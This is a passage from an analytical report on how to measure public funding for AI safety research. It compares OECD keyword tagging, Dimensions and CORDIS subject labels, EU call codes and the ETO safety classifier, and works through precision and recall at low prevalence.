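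The choice of final year also matters because EU funding doubled between 2018 and 2019, an increase that raises the longer series but falls just outside the comparable one. ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank in Washington, reports from the same study that combined AI funding from NIH and NSF rose from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019. That is less than half of the 2019 total, although the two agencies account for more than three-quarters of the money over the whole period. The total fell in 2006 and 2007 because of cuts in EU funds, and in 2014 because NIH spent less on AI. These figures therefore reflect the budget cycles of a few large funders as well as changes in research, and figures for safety funding from the same sources would too.

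NSF, the UK research councils, the Dutch Research Council and Innovate UK had the largest AI shares of their R&D funding in 2019, at between 10 and 15 per cent each. Shares are better than totals for comparing agencies of different sizes, but they depend just as heavily on the broad definition of AI. If a funder's biologists and geologists start using machine learning, its AI share will rise even if it gives no more money to AI research itself.

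### Whether the topics include safety

The team also wanted to know what kinds of AI research the money paid for. It used Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a form of topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. The method treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. The probability of a word in a document is then:

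P(word | document) = Σ P(word | topic) × P(topic | document)

The sum runs over all topics. The program finds the topics without being given them, by adjusting both sets of probabilities until they fit the texts. People then name each topic based on its most probable words. "Tumour", "scan" and "diagnosis" might form one topic, and "robot", "arm" and "grasp" another.

The OECD team ran this separately for each agency, compared the results by hand and merged them into 21 topics under five themes: general AI techniques, fields of AI such as computer vision, medical applications, other applications, and "AI prerequisites and impact". The most common projects dealt with fields or techniques in six of the thirteen sources, and with applications in the other seven. Safety and ethics would fit best under prerequisites and impact, but the team's examples for that theme are education, training and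 social impact, so the theme can't be used to measure safety funding.

Topic modelling is poorly suited to finding a small subject that cuts across others. A project to make tumour detection reliable on scans from an unfamiliar hospital would share most of its vocabulary with ordinary medical imaging. The program might assign 70 per cent of the abstract to a medical topic and 25 per cent to machine learning, leaving almost nothing to indicate safety. It would assign a robotics project with the same aim mostly to robotics. Safety would emerge as a topic only if enough projects shared a distinctive vocabulary, so its absence from the list of topics would be weak evidence of how much safety research the agencies funded.

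### Fundstat after 2021

The OECD next used Fundstat to study the response to the pandemic. In *Measuring governments' R&D funding response to COVID-19*, Aristodemou, Galindo-Rueda and colleagues (2023) developed automatic classification tools to find the relevant projects, mapped their topics and divided the money among the World Health Organization's research priorities. Finding these projects was easier than finding AI projects, let alone AI safety projects, because "COVID-19" is a nearly perfect core term that nobody used before 2020 and that has no second meaning. Dividing the projects among priorities is more like finding AI safety grants, since a person or a program has to classify each project by its purpose.

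Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, moved further from word lists by training a classifier on researchers' own assessments of how their work related to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. They then applied it to the Fundstat projects. Funders could collect labels for AI safety in the same way, by asking grant holders whether their project was meant to make AI safer. Grant holders know the full proposal, but they would have an interest in pleasing the funder, and each would have their own idea of what safety means.

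The OECD doesn't seem to have repeated its tagging of AI projects for the years after 2019. Its newer AI figures come from a different method. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) took economy-wide totals for items such as R&D, software and the pay of computing specialists, and multiplied each by an estimate of AI's share, based on patents, university courses and workforce statistics. They estimated that AI investment in the European Union in 2023 was €257 billion, about 73 per cent of it private. R&D made up 13 per cent of the total, or roughly €33 billion. An earlier European Commission estimate, which they cite, put the EU's total AI investment in 2020 at no more than €16 billion. Three years of growth can't plausibly explain a sixteenfold difference, so most of it must come from what each study counted. Fonteneau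 and colleagues warn that the 2021 Fundstat study and other project-level counts "cannot be easily compared".

This method doesn't use data on individual projects, so it can't produce a figure for AI safety without a reliable estimate of safety's share. An analyst could multiply the R&D figure by the federation's 6 per cent for robustness and safety, but that share comes from one directorate of one American agency and has no known connection to private research in Europe.

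### Applying the rule to AI safety

A safety version of the OECD's list would need a new base list. In choosing it, the analyst would be choosing a definition of safety before tagging any grants, and that choice would largely determine the result. Word2vec would lead to terms about human preferences and reward if the base list came from papers on alignment, but to terms about stability and formal proofs if it came from control engineering.

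The split between core and non-core terms is also much more uneven for AI safety than for AI. For example, the core terms could be "AI safety", "AI alignment" and "adversarial robustness", and the non-core terms "safe", "safety", "robust", "alignment", "trustworthy", "explainable" and "risk", with plurals. The titles of six awards already described provide a quick test of this split.

| Title | Terms found | Result |
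|---|---|---|
| Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment | Core: AI alignment | Tagged, correctly |
| Responsiveness to Heterogeneous Preferences in AI Alignment and Deployment | Core: AI alignment | Tagged, correctly |
| Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control | Non-core: safety, alignment | Tagged; correct only under a wide definition |
| Safety by Design: Protecting Adolescents from Online Risks | Non-core: safety, risk | Tagged, wrongly |
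| An agentic, multi-layer, GenAI-powered backbone to make an AI system explainable | Non-core: explainable | Missed |
| OpenTrustLLM | None | Missed |

The rule finds "alignment" in the third title only if the program splits the word at its bracket. The core terms produce no wrong matches here but find only two awards. The non-core terms produce one wrong match and one doubtful one, and still miss the EU project.

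Abstracts contain many more words than titles, so searching them would probably recover some of the missed awards. It would also add false hits. Requiring each project to pass the OECD's AI rule as well would remove many of these, but not those caused by words AI researchers use to praise their own methods. An abstract about using machine learning to make "robust" forecasts of crop yields and lower the "risk" of food shortages would pass both tests.

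The rule can tag many more unrelated awards than safety awards. In a set of 1,000 AI awards, 60 would be about safety at the federation's rate of 6 per cent. If the rule finds 80 per cent of those, it tags 48 of them. If a fifth of the other 940 abstracts also contain two non-core terms, it wrongly tags another 188. Only 48 of the 236 tagged awards, or about 20 per cent, would then be about safety, and the combined funding of the tagged awards would be a very poor estimate of total safety funding. The result would still be quite useful for choosing what to read, because a person could find 48 of the 60 safety awards by reading 236 abstracts instead of 1,000.

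## Ready-made subject labels in Dimensions and CORDIS

The OECD team had to write its own word list because its thirteen databases had no common label for AI. Dimensions and CORDIS label projects by subject, so an analyst can find all the AI grants in seconds. But neither database seems to have a label for AI safety, and the published counts below cover AI grants in general.

### How Dimensions labels a grant

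The main labels in Dimensions are the Fields of Research, part of the official classification that Australia and New Zealand use for research statistics. The scheme has three levels. "Information and computing sciences" (46) is a division, "Machine learning" (4611) is a group within it, and "Adversarial machine learning" (461101) is a field within that group. Herzog and Lunn (2018), in *Response to the letter 'Field classification of publications in Dimensions'*, explain that Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, chose the scheme partly because it could train a classifier on grants that Australia's two main research funders had already coded by hand.

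Porter, Hawizy and Hook (2022), in *Recategorising research*, describe how the classifier works. It counts the words and short phrases in a text and gives more weight to rare ones, using a measure called TF-IDF. In the usual version, the weight of a term is:

weight = (number of times the term occurs in the text) × ln(*N* ÷ *n*)

Here *N* is the number of texts in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the term. Suppose 6,000 of 60,000 grants contain "robust" and 60 contain "adversarial". Each occurrence of "robust" then has a weight of ln 10, or 2.3, and each occurrence of "adversarial" has a weight of ln 1,000, or 6.9.

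For each category, the classifier multiplies the weight of every term by a number learned for that term and adds up the results. The number is positive for terms typical of the category and negative for terms that count against it. A standard method, the support vector machine, sets these numbers to separate the examples in the category from all the others by the widest possible margin. The classifier then ranks the categories by score, and a grant can receive more than one label. A phrase that never occurred in the training texts has no number, so it adds nothing to any score, even if it is central to the grant's abstract.

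The choice of training texts therefore matters a great deal. The original set was just over 60,000 Australian grants, whose descriptions were short and reflected Australian priorities. When the official classification changed in 2020, Porter and colleagues built a much larger set, mostly from research papers. They gave papers the code of the grant that had funded them, took others from journals with a category's name in the title, and added papers that universities had coded themselves. For 42 groups, these sources didn't provide enough examples, so they wrote search terms to find them. An analyst who uses the labels to avoid keyword lists may therefore still be relying on one for these groups.

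The new classifier labelled 4.25 million of the 6.27 million grants in Dimensions, or 67.8 per cent. Part of the reason the rest have no label is that the classifier needs a minimum amount of text, as Dimensions' *What is the background behind the Fields of Research (FoR) classification system?* explains. A paper with too little text can take its journal's label, but a grant has no journal. If AI safety grants went unlabelled at the average rate, a filter based on labels would find at most 68 per cent of them. The loss is probably smaller for NSF, which publishes abstracts for its awards.

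It is hard to tell how accurate the labels are. Porter and colleagues trained the classifier three times, each time on two-thirds of the examples, and tested it on the rest, but they publish no analysis of precision and recall. Herzog and Lunn say the original labels for grants were about as reliable as hand coding, but they also give no figures.

They do discuss one failure in detail. Lutz Bornmann, who studies research evaluation, looked up the labels on his own publications, about 260 in all. The scheme had no category for his subject, and the software had put none of his work in the closest one, library and information studies. With better training examples, a test version put more than 45 per cent of the 201 publications that had abstracts in that category. Adjusting it to favour recall, and including the publications without abstracts, raised the figure to 90 per cent of the full 262,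 but risked applying the label to too many other publications. AI safety has no category of its own either, so its grants are probably scattered over several neighbouring ones. An analyst could check this quickly by looking up the labels on a few dozen known safety awards.

### Codes for adversarial machine learning and fairness

The 2020 classification has some fields close to AI safety, which are listed in Avondale University's *Fields of Research summary* (2024). But they are all at the third level, and Dimensions assigns only the top two levels, divisions and groups. Users can therefore filter its grants by the groups in the second column of this table, but not by the codes in the first.

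| Field close to AI safety | Group available in Dimensions | Other fields in the same group |
|---|---|---|
| 461101 Adversarial machine learning | 4611 Machine learning | Deep learning; neural networks; reinforcement learning |
| 460805 Fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems | 4608 Human-centred computing | Computing education; social robotics; information visualisation |
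| 460604 Dependable systems | 4606 Distributed computing and systems software | Cloud computing; operating systems; mobile computing |
| 461203 Formal methods for software | 4612 Software engineering | Programming languages; software architecture |

The groups are far too broad to substitute for the fields. Filtering for "Machine learning" would return a grant on attacks that fool image classifiers, along with every other grant on deep learning. It could easily miss a fairness project labelled only as human-centred computing.

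Digital Science left out the third level because it had too few examples for each code. The 2008 classification had 1,238 fields and 157 groups, so 60,000 grants would average about 50 examples per field and about 380 per group. Adversarial machine learning would have had none, because the computing division had no such field in 2008. An analyst interested only in Australia could use the funders' own records, which do have six-digit codes, but Porter and colleagues warn that people's choice of codes is influenced by incentives to get funding.

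Better training data would not solve the whole problem, because the Fields of Research classify work by its subject and methods. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification (ANZSRC)* includes a companion scheme, Socio-Economic Objectives, which classifies research by its intended purpose, but Dimensions doesn't include it. That scheme would suit AI safety better, since research on learning from human preferences can be meant to make a system safer or just more useful.

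Dimensions has other schemes that are closer to what a safety analyst would want. One sorts research by the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Another emulates the 237 categories that NIH uses to report to the US Congress, some of them as narrow as a single rare disease. So the software can handle narrow categories and categories based on purpose. AI safety seems to lack a funder that needs the figures and a large enough set of expert-coded grants.

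Until then, an analyst can search the text of the records. Dimensions' *Grants*, a guide for programmers, lists options for searching the title and abstract, or the "concepts", which are phrases that software has extracted from the text. Searching for "adversarial machine learning" this way is an ordinary keyword search, with the usual errors, but it covers hundreds of funders at once. The default option searches every field, so it is safer to select title and abstract.

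Adding up yearly grant amounts in Dimensions can overstate funding, because the database repeats a grant's full value for every year it is active. Niekum's $599,969 award on human preferences runs from September 2025 to August 2028, which touches four calendar years, so the yearly figures would add up to $2.4 million. Dimensions has a separate function that gives correct yearly amounts.

### A count of 19,459 federal AI grants

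Schoeberl and Dohmen (2023), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, used these labels in *Spurring Science* to make one of the widest counts of US government AI grants. They took 235,692 competitive grants from Dimensions, awarded by 45 federal agencies between January 2017 and May 2023, and counted every grant labelled "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing" as AI. This gave 19,459 grants, or 8.3 per cent of the total. AI's share was steady from year to year, at 8 to 9 per cent of grants and about 8 per cent of grant money.

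The main benefit of the labels here is that they cover many agencies. NSF awarded about 8,800 of the AI grants, and more than half came from other agencies, including 2,300 from the Navy and 2,000 from NIH. AI made up 28 per cent of the Navy's grants, 13 per cent of NSF's and 2 per cent of NIH's. The Federation of American Scientists' sample covered one NSF directorate, so it could not include any safety research funded by the military. A random sample from the 19,459 AI grants could be used to repeat that hand coding for the whole government.

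The label covers more than AI. It comes from the 2008 classification, and the University of South Australia's *Division 08 Information and Computing Sciences* shows that the group also included computer graphics, virtual reality, and simulation and modelling. This may partly explain why the count gives NSF almost 1,400 AI grants a year, nearly three times the about 500 new AI projects that GovCIO Media reported for fiscal year 2023. Another reason may be that NSF often splits a project shared by several universities into separate awards. The 2020 classification has separate groups for artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and graphics, so anyone updating the count would have to decide which to combine.

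Schoeberl and Dohmen checked the data by reading the titles and descriptions of 200 randomly chosen grants. They concluded that the labels were reliable enough for their purposes but published no error rate for the field of research. A random sample of 200 grants would contain only about 17 labelled as AI. Even if all 17 labels were right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for precision would run from 82 to 100 per cent.

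The sample is even less informative about missed grants. Each AI grant found among the 183 unlabelled grants would represent almost 1,200 in the full dataset. Even if the readers found none, the upper end of the interval would be 2 per cent of the unlabelled grants, or about 4,400, nearly a quarter of the published AI total. Reading 100 grants with the AI label and 100 from related fields without it would have been much more useful.

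The study does not report how much of the AI money went to safety. It concludes that more research is needed on which AI topics each agency funds.

### A flat share and a rising total

The flat share and the OECD's finding that AI funding from comparable sources quadrupled between 2008 and 2018 can both be right. The two periods hardly overlap. The OECD added up money from several countries and the European Union but included only NSF and NIH for the United States, while Schoeberl and Dohmen counted grants from 45 American agencies. A total can also rise while a share stays flat. If total grant funding grows from $30 billion to $36 billion and AI's share stays at 8 per cent, AI funding rises by a fifth, from $2.4 billion to $2.88 billion.

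The two methods also treat applied work differently. The OECD's rule counts a cancer project as AI even if it mentions machine learning only once. The Dimensions classifier weighs all the words in the abstract, so it would probably give the project a medical label and might not add the AI one. As machine learning spreads into other sciences, it would therefore raise the OECD's total much more than the AI share in Dimensions.

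The classifier may also have missed some growth. At the OECD's rate of about 15 per cent a year, AI funding doubles in five years, so its share could have stayed flat only if AI funding grew much more slowly after 2017 or all other grants grew unusually fast. The labels in *Spurring Science* use the name of a 2008 category, and the classifier for that scheme was trained on older Australian grants. Porter and colleagues found that their retrained version labelled a larger share of recent papers, which they attribute to it handling changes in language better. The older classifier may therefore have left recent AI grants with new vocabulary unlabelled or given them another label. Nobody seems to have tested this by counting the same federal grants under both versions.

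### How CORDIS assigns EuroSciVoc labels

EuroSciVoc, the CORDIS taxonomy, covers more than 1,000 fields. Its top two levels follow the OECD's standard list of research fields. According to CORDIS's *The European Science Vocabulary*, the lower levels contain established fields and newer topics that software finds in project descriptions. A category for AI safety could therefore appear if enough projects used the term, but EuroSciVoc doesn't seem to have one yet.

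CORDIS's *Semi-Automatic Project Classification* sets out the procedure in six steps:

1. The software gathers the project's title, objectives and any published summaries of progress, and removes formatting codes and stray spaces.
2. It identifies the broad scientific domain of the text.
3. It extracts keywords and common combinations of words.
4. It weights the keywords and domains under fixed rules and ranks the categories by relevance.
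5. It selects the categories with the highest combined scores, taking account of their place in the hierarchy.
6. It discards those below a minimum score and recommends up to five of the rest.

The limit of five categories matters for safety research because safety projects usually also involve an application. For example, the EU project TRUMAN develops defences against attacks on the privacy, fairness and security of AI systems and, according to its CORDIS description, will test them in marketing, IT, finance and healthcare. Each of those words could add its own category. Even if EuroSciVoc had a category for AI safety, it might rank sixth for some projects and be left out.

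People review only some of the results, because CORDIS receives more than 400 projects a month. A green badge marks the labels that a person has validated, which is more than Dimensions offers. CORDIS describes this checking as "opportunistic". Journalists and project teams are encouraged to verify the labels when CORDIS publishes an article about a project, and registered users can suggest other labels. Projects that get an article probably have fuller descriptions than average, and CORDIS acknowledges that the software does better with more text. An error rate calculated from the badged projects would therefore probably understate the error rate for the rest.

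The labels also change over time. CORDIS updates them when it revises the taxonomy, and a project's progress reports add new text to classify. An analyst who filters for "artificial intelligence" in two different years could therefore get different lists from the same set of old projects, so it helps to save the project numbers and the search date. CORDIS advises users not to rely on the labels for specific purposes without checking them.

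### The European Research Council's AI portfolio

The European Research Council (ERC) funds research on subjects that scientists choose themselves. Its *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* reports 1,048 AI projects from 2007 to 2022, about 7 per cent of everything the ERC funded. The share has been above 10 per cent every year since 2015 and reached nearly 15 per cent in 2021.

The ERC included projects that develop, apply or study AI, and those that investigate its effects. A legal scholar's project on automated decisions would count, as would an ecologist's use of image recognition. This definition is considerably broader than the Dimensions label, which helps explain why the ERC's share is higher. The summary doesn't describe how staff found the projects, whether by keywords, EuroSciVoc labels or reading, so readers can't estimate how many the staff missed.

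Some of the published numbers also need correcting or explaining. The summary gives the budget as "€ 2 010 billion", which would be almost €2 billion per project. It presumably means €2.01 billion, which gives a much more plausible €1.9 million per project. The summary also reports that the AI share grew by 21.59 per cent between 2013 and 2021, but doesn't make clear whether this is yearly or total growth. It seems too low for total growth, since the share rose from below 10 per cent to nearly 15, an increase of about half or more.

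The full ERC report discusses ethical issues in these projects and the safeguards against them, but the summary has no figure for safety research. The portfolio is still worth searching, because someone could read the 1,048 project descriptions in a few weeks and would probably find safety projects that the EU had not requested in any call.

### Selecting projects by EU call topic

In much of the rest of Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027, the European Commission instead publishes topics and researchers propose projects to fit them. One of the topics closest to AI safety is the 2024 topic on explainable and robust AI. CORDIS's *Explainable and Robust AI* gives the full text of the call, which is for systems that work safely in real conditions, explain their conclusions and detect when they have reached their limits. The call also mentions generative models that produce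 false information.

Filtering by this topic should have high precision for trustworthy AI in the EU's sense, since evaluators judge each proposal against the call. The filter also doesn't depend on what applicants call their projects, whereas a search for the whole word "robust" would miss the name of RobustifAI, an EU project in CORDIS on robust generative AI.

Precision could be much lower under a narrower definition of AI safety. The call allows many methods, including brain-inspired computing, continual learning and data-efficient learning, which could equally make AI more capable. HaDEA, the EU agency that manages many of these grants, uses the trustworthy AI label just as broadly. Its *EU-funded projects addressing the challenges of trustworthy AI* (2026) lists TRUMAN alongside TURING, which builds generative models of physical systems such as turbulence and weather. Its models are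 meant to be robust and to handle uncertainty, but many people would call TURING physics research.

Low recall is the bigger weakness of searching by topic code. The topic had a budget of €15 million, enough for two projects at €7.5 million each, according to Dham's *Explainable & Robust AI*, a presentation from the EU's delegation to India. HaDEA's article describes six projects, so most of them presumably came through other topics. A search for the 2024 code would also miss projects from a 2021 AI topic that CORDIS lists in the same part of the programme.

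A single topic can have more than one code. According to Ideal-ist, the Commission first planned this one as HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-01-06, with €30 million, and cancelled it in late 2023. It reopened the topic in April 2024 as HORIZON-CL4-2024-HUMAN-03-02, with €15 million. CORDIS still lists the call text under the cancelled code. An analyst who searched with that code would find no projects, and one who used the budget from the first announcement would overstate the funding by €15 million.

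Even a complete list of topics would miss the grants for which researchers choose their own subject. For example, an ERC grant for a theory of how AI systems acquire goals would carry only a general ERC code. It would also have been a poor fit for the explainable AI topic, because the cancelled version expected projects to produce technology tested at least in a laboratory. Topic codes therefore favour applied projects by large consortia and leave out much of the theoretical work, so a total based on them reflects what the Commission asked for more than what European researchers chose to study.

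## A classifier trained to recognise AI safety papers

Dimensions and CORDIS have no label for AI safety, but the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Schoeberl and Dohmen counted federal AI grants, has built a classifier that adds one to research papers. It was trained to label papers as people would when applying a written definition. CSET's public data project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), uses the label in the Research Almanac, a website on research trends. ETO has published the definition, the training procedure and the test results, so this is one of the best-documented attempts to identify AI safety research automatically. Nobody seems to have published results from running the classifier on grants.

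### What ETO counts as AI safety

The definition covers research "focused on ensuring that AI systems effectively perform their intended functions" with few harmful side effects in real use. A system can do well in the laboratory and then fail because the data has changed or someone feeds it malicious inputs. ETO adds rules of thumb for common subjects.

| Usually in | Usually out |
|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar, noisy or hostile inputs | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
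| Explainability | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Reward specification: giving a system goals that capture what people want | Most public policy research |
| Alignment with human values and intentions | Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their data | Using AI against problems elsewhere, such as crime |
| Monitoring, control and testing of systems in use | Research agendas and surveys of researchers |

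A paper counts as "focused on" safety only if safety is its main subject and the connection is direct. A short impact assessment in an otherwise unrelated paper isn't enough. A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably qualify, but an argument that AI developers should prefer utilitarian ethics probably wouldn't. A new variant of gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, wouldn't qualify even though better accuracy helps reliability. Papers whose argument or relevance to AI is unclear don't qualify either.

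These rules exclude a paper on how AI might eventually destabilise governments, because the effect is indirect, but include one on racial bias in credit scoring. ETO deliberately made the definition broad and warns people with narrower concerns that its figures may describe a different body of research. The definition is fairly close to what the Federation of American Scientists called trustworthy AI, except that it leaves out privacy, which lowers the total.

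A narrower definition of safety can change most of the labels. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compares its own classification of papers with an earlier one that, like ETO's, counts robustness and explainability as safety. Of the 1,882 papers classed as safety under the earlier scheme, only 27 per cent were classed as safety under the new one, while 31 per cent went to a separate class for reliability and 32 per cent to general machine learning. Agreement on ethics was much higher, at 81 per cent. An analyst who uses the narrower definition would find many of ETO's labels wrong even if the classifier reproduced ETO's definition perfectly.

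### Training on imperfect rules

CSET staff tested the definition by using it to label articles, and revised it over several rounds. They then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant to AI safety or not, according to ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles. Some of the 2,806 came from AI research in general, and others from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety papers were likely. If 6 per cent of AI articles are about safety, a random selection of the same size would have contained only about 170 safety articles.

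The team supplemented these labels with weak supervision, which trains a classifier on the combined output of many imperfect rules. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. People write short programs called labelling functions, each of which assigns a category or abstains. Software then estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without needing the correct answers.

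A simplified example with three rules shows how this is possible. Rule A votes that an article is about safety if its abstract mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Rule B does so if the article appeared at a safety workshop, and rule C does so unless the abstract stresses benchmark scores. Each rule votes "not safety" on all other articles. Suppose A and B agree on 74 per cent of articles, A and C on 66 per cent, and B and C on 62 per cent.

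Give each rule a score of 2 × accuracy − 1, so that a coin flip scores 0 and a perfect rule scores 1. If the rules make their mistakes independently, and each is as accurate on safety articles as on others, then 2 × agreement − 1 for any pair equals the product of their scores:

*a* × *b* = 0.48, *a* × *c* = 0.32, *b* × *c* = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.64. If the rules are better than chance, *a* is 0.8 and rule A is right 90 per cent of the time. The same steps give 80 per cent for B and 70 per cent for C.

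Suppose rule A votes for safety on an article and the other two rules vote against. A simple majority would reject it. If half of all articles are about safety, the odds that this one is are 9/1 × 1/4 × 3/7, or 27 to 28, a probability of 49 per cent. The software keeps this probability as the label, so the final classifier learns little from such a doubtful case. It learns much more from an article that all three rules vote for, where the probability is 99 per cent.

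The calculation fails if rules make the same mistakes. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme example with ten rules. Five are identical and right half the time, while the other five are independent and right 99 per cent of the time. Software that assumed all ten were independent would rate the identical rules as 100 per cent accurate and the better rules as 50 per cent accurate. Snorkel therefore looks for correlated rules and allows for them. Keyword rules for AI safety can easily be correlated because several may depend on variants of one phrase.

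In the last step, a classifier learns from the probabilities which features of a text are associated with the category, so it can recognise cases that no rule covers. In a test on medical texts, a classifier trained this way correctly linked magnesium to a muscle disease in a sentence that none of the 33 rules had labelled.

For AI safety, ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the hand-labelled ones. It used 70 per cent of the combined set for training, 15 per cent for developing rules and 15 per cent for testing. The team wrote 83 rules, called labelling functions, and kept only those that were at least 74 per cent precise on the development set. Sixty-nine of the functions looked for words, patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and the other 14 used groups of similar articles that software had found. An average article received about five votes from the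 functions. The final classifier used logistic regression, which adds up weighted evidence and converts the sum into a probability.

Using the publication year to identify safety articles can distort estimates of growth. If a rule treats older articles as unlikely to be about safety, some of the rise in tagged articles may come from the rule.

### Results on hand-labelled papers

On the hand-labelled articles in its test set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1 per cent and a recall of 79.8 per cent. About a quarter of the articles it tagged were not about AI safety, and it missed about a fifth of the AI safety articles. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports that CSET's cybersecurity classifier did about as well, with 80 per cent precision and 75 per cent recall. A cybersecurity classifier is easier to train, because authors on a large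 preprint server already label their own cybersecurity papers.

ETO doesn't state how many of the test articles were about safety, but the number can be estimated from its F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The F1 score is 76.3 per cent for safety articles and averages 82.5 per cent across safety and non-safety articles. These scores are consistent only if about 31 per cent of the test articles were about safety and the classifier wrongly tagged about 13 per cent of the rest as safety articles. If the hand-labelled articles were spread evenly over the three sets, the test set had about 420, including about 130 on safety. The 95 per cent confidence intervals would then be about 65 to 80 per cent for precision and 72 to 86 per cent for recall.

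People applying the definition also disagreed. Other CSET researchers labelled 256 of the articles a second time, and the two labels matched 75 per cent of the time. Two people who each marked 31 per cent of articles at random would match 57 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic implies that the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85 per cent of test articles, more often than a second person did. This may be because the articles labelled twice were harder than average, or because the classifier learned the first group's labelling habits. In the second case, its score overstates how well it would match anyone else's labels.

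### Precision when safety grants are rare

ETO's precision applies to a collection in which almost a third of the articles are about safety, but safety grants are much rarer in a funding database. The false-alarm rate is the share of other records that a classifier wrongly tags. If it stays the same, precision falls with prevalence:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

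The table applies this to 10,000 grants and a hypothetical classifier that is better than ETO's, with 85 per cent recall and a 2 per cent false-alarm rate.

| Prevalence | Safety grants tagged | Other grants tagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 2,635 | 138 | 95% |
| 5% | 425 | 190 | 69% |
| 1% | 85 | 198 | 30% |

The classifier is the same in every row. At 1 per cent prevalence it tags 283 grants when only 100 are about safety, so a total based on its tags would be nearly three times the true figure.

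Both lower rates are realistic. The federation's 6 per cent for robustness and safety is close to the first. If it also held for the 13 per cent of NSF grants that Schoeberl and Dohmen counted as AI, 0.8 per cent of all NSF grants would be about robustness and safety. It is therefore much better to select the AI grants first and then look for safety grants among them. ETO does the same with papers, tagging one as safety only if a separate classifier has tagged it as AI.

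A false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent is possible for well-defined subjects. Grant Witness' *Added NIH spending category predictions for recent grants* (2026) describes a classifier for medical grants whose false-alarm rate was 1.8 per cent for Alzheimer's disease and 2.1 per cent for cancer. The average over all categories was 4.7 per cent, and the classifier missed up to 15 per cent of true cases in very rare categories. With a 4.7 per cent false-alarm rate and 85 per cent recall, precision would be 49 per cent at a prevalence of 5 per cent, and 15 per cent at a prevalence of 1 per cent. AI safety has much fuzzier boundaries than Alzheimer's disease, so an analyst should probably expect results closer to these.

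If 5 per cent of grants were about safety, ETO's own 13 per cent false-alarm rate would give a precision of only 24 per cent. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because many of the unrelated articles in ETO's test came from places that publish safety research and so were harder to reject than an average AI grant would be. A higher cut-off would also reduce false alarms. If only 1 per cent of grants were about safety, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.4 per cent to reach 70 per cent precision with 85 per cent recall.

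### From paper abstracts to award abstracts

Grant abstracts are also written differently from paper abstracts. A paper's abstract reports what the researchers did, but a grant's abstract describes what they plan to do and often includes passages on student training and public benefits. Here is an invented example: "This project will develop faster ways to train neural networks. It will support trustworthy AI and teach students about fairness and robustness." A classifier that adds up evidence from individual words could easily accept this abstract, even though a person applying ETO's "focused on" test would reject it.

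Grants also lack some useful clues that papers contain. ETO's guidance treats papers that stress benchmark gains as less likely to be about safety, but a project that hasn't started has no results to report. Grants have no publication venue either. ETO used venues in its labelling rules but doesn't make clear whether the final classifier needs them.

There is some evidence that classifiers trained on papers can also work on grants. In *Mapping Climate Change Research via Open Repositories & AI*, Bovenzi, Duran-Silva and colleagues (2022) trained 25 classifiers on publications, one for each field in which the European Research Council awards grants, and tested them on project descriptions. F1 scores ranged from about 79 per cent for research on society and diversity to 97 per cent for astronomy, and computer science scored 91 per cent.

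This was easier than finding safety grants, because the fields are broad and computer science made up 11 per cent of the test projects. The team had also chosen its training papers partly for their similarity to project descriptions in the same field. ETO didn't select its papers this way, so its classifier would probably lose more accuracy on grants.

Another result from the same study suggests that the wording of grants might inflate a count. Bovenzi and colleagues searched Danish research of all kinds with one list of climate terms, which matched 2 per cent of papers in OpenAlex, an open database of publications, but 14.6 per cent of EU-funded projects. They attribute the difference to the EU's climate priorities, which must explain much of it. Some of it may also arise because applicants have a reason to mention a funder's priorities.

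An analyst could remove the passages that mislead the classifier. Smith, Lu and Fan's *From Funding to Findings (FIND)* (2025) used a small language model to separate the existing facts in NSF award abstracts from the proposed investigations. Running the classifier on the proposed investigations alone would exclude background about the dangers of AI, though promises about safer technology might remain. A more direct remedy would be to label a few hundred grants by hand and add them to the training set. The analyst would need labelled grants anyway to test the classifier.

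### Research fields and social purposes

An earlier project tagged NSF grants without using papers. Researchers at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, did the work for the NSF centre that compiles US science statistics. They labelled awards by scientific discipline and by socioeconomic objective, meaning the public purpose the research serves. *Machine-Learning Based Classification of Research Grant Award Records* (Alexander, Freyman and Byrnes, 2015) explains the procedure. Software grouped award abstracts that used similar words, and the team built a profile of typical words for each category from outside sources. The software then matched each group to the closest profile.

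The team checked the discipline labels against the NSF programmes that had funded the awards, and the objective labels against the "field of application" that NSF staff had entered for some grants.

| Category | Type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archaeology | Discipline | 100% | 97% |
| Political science | Discipline | 99% | 73% |
| Social psychology | Discipline | 94% | 72% |
| Agriculture | Objective | 37% | 90% |
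| Climate | Objective | 77% | 93% |
| Law | Objective | 96% | 90% |
| Health | Objective | 79% | 52% |

In each of the eight disciplines tested, precision was at least 93 per cent and recall at least 72 per cent. The results for objectives were much less reliable. Nearly two-thirds of the awards tagged as agriculture had a different official label, and the software missed almost half of the health awards.

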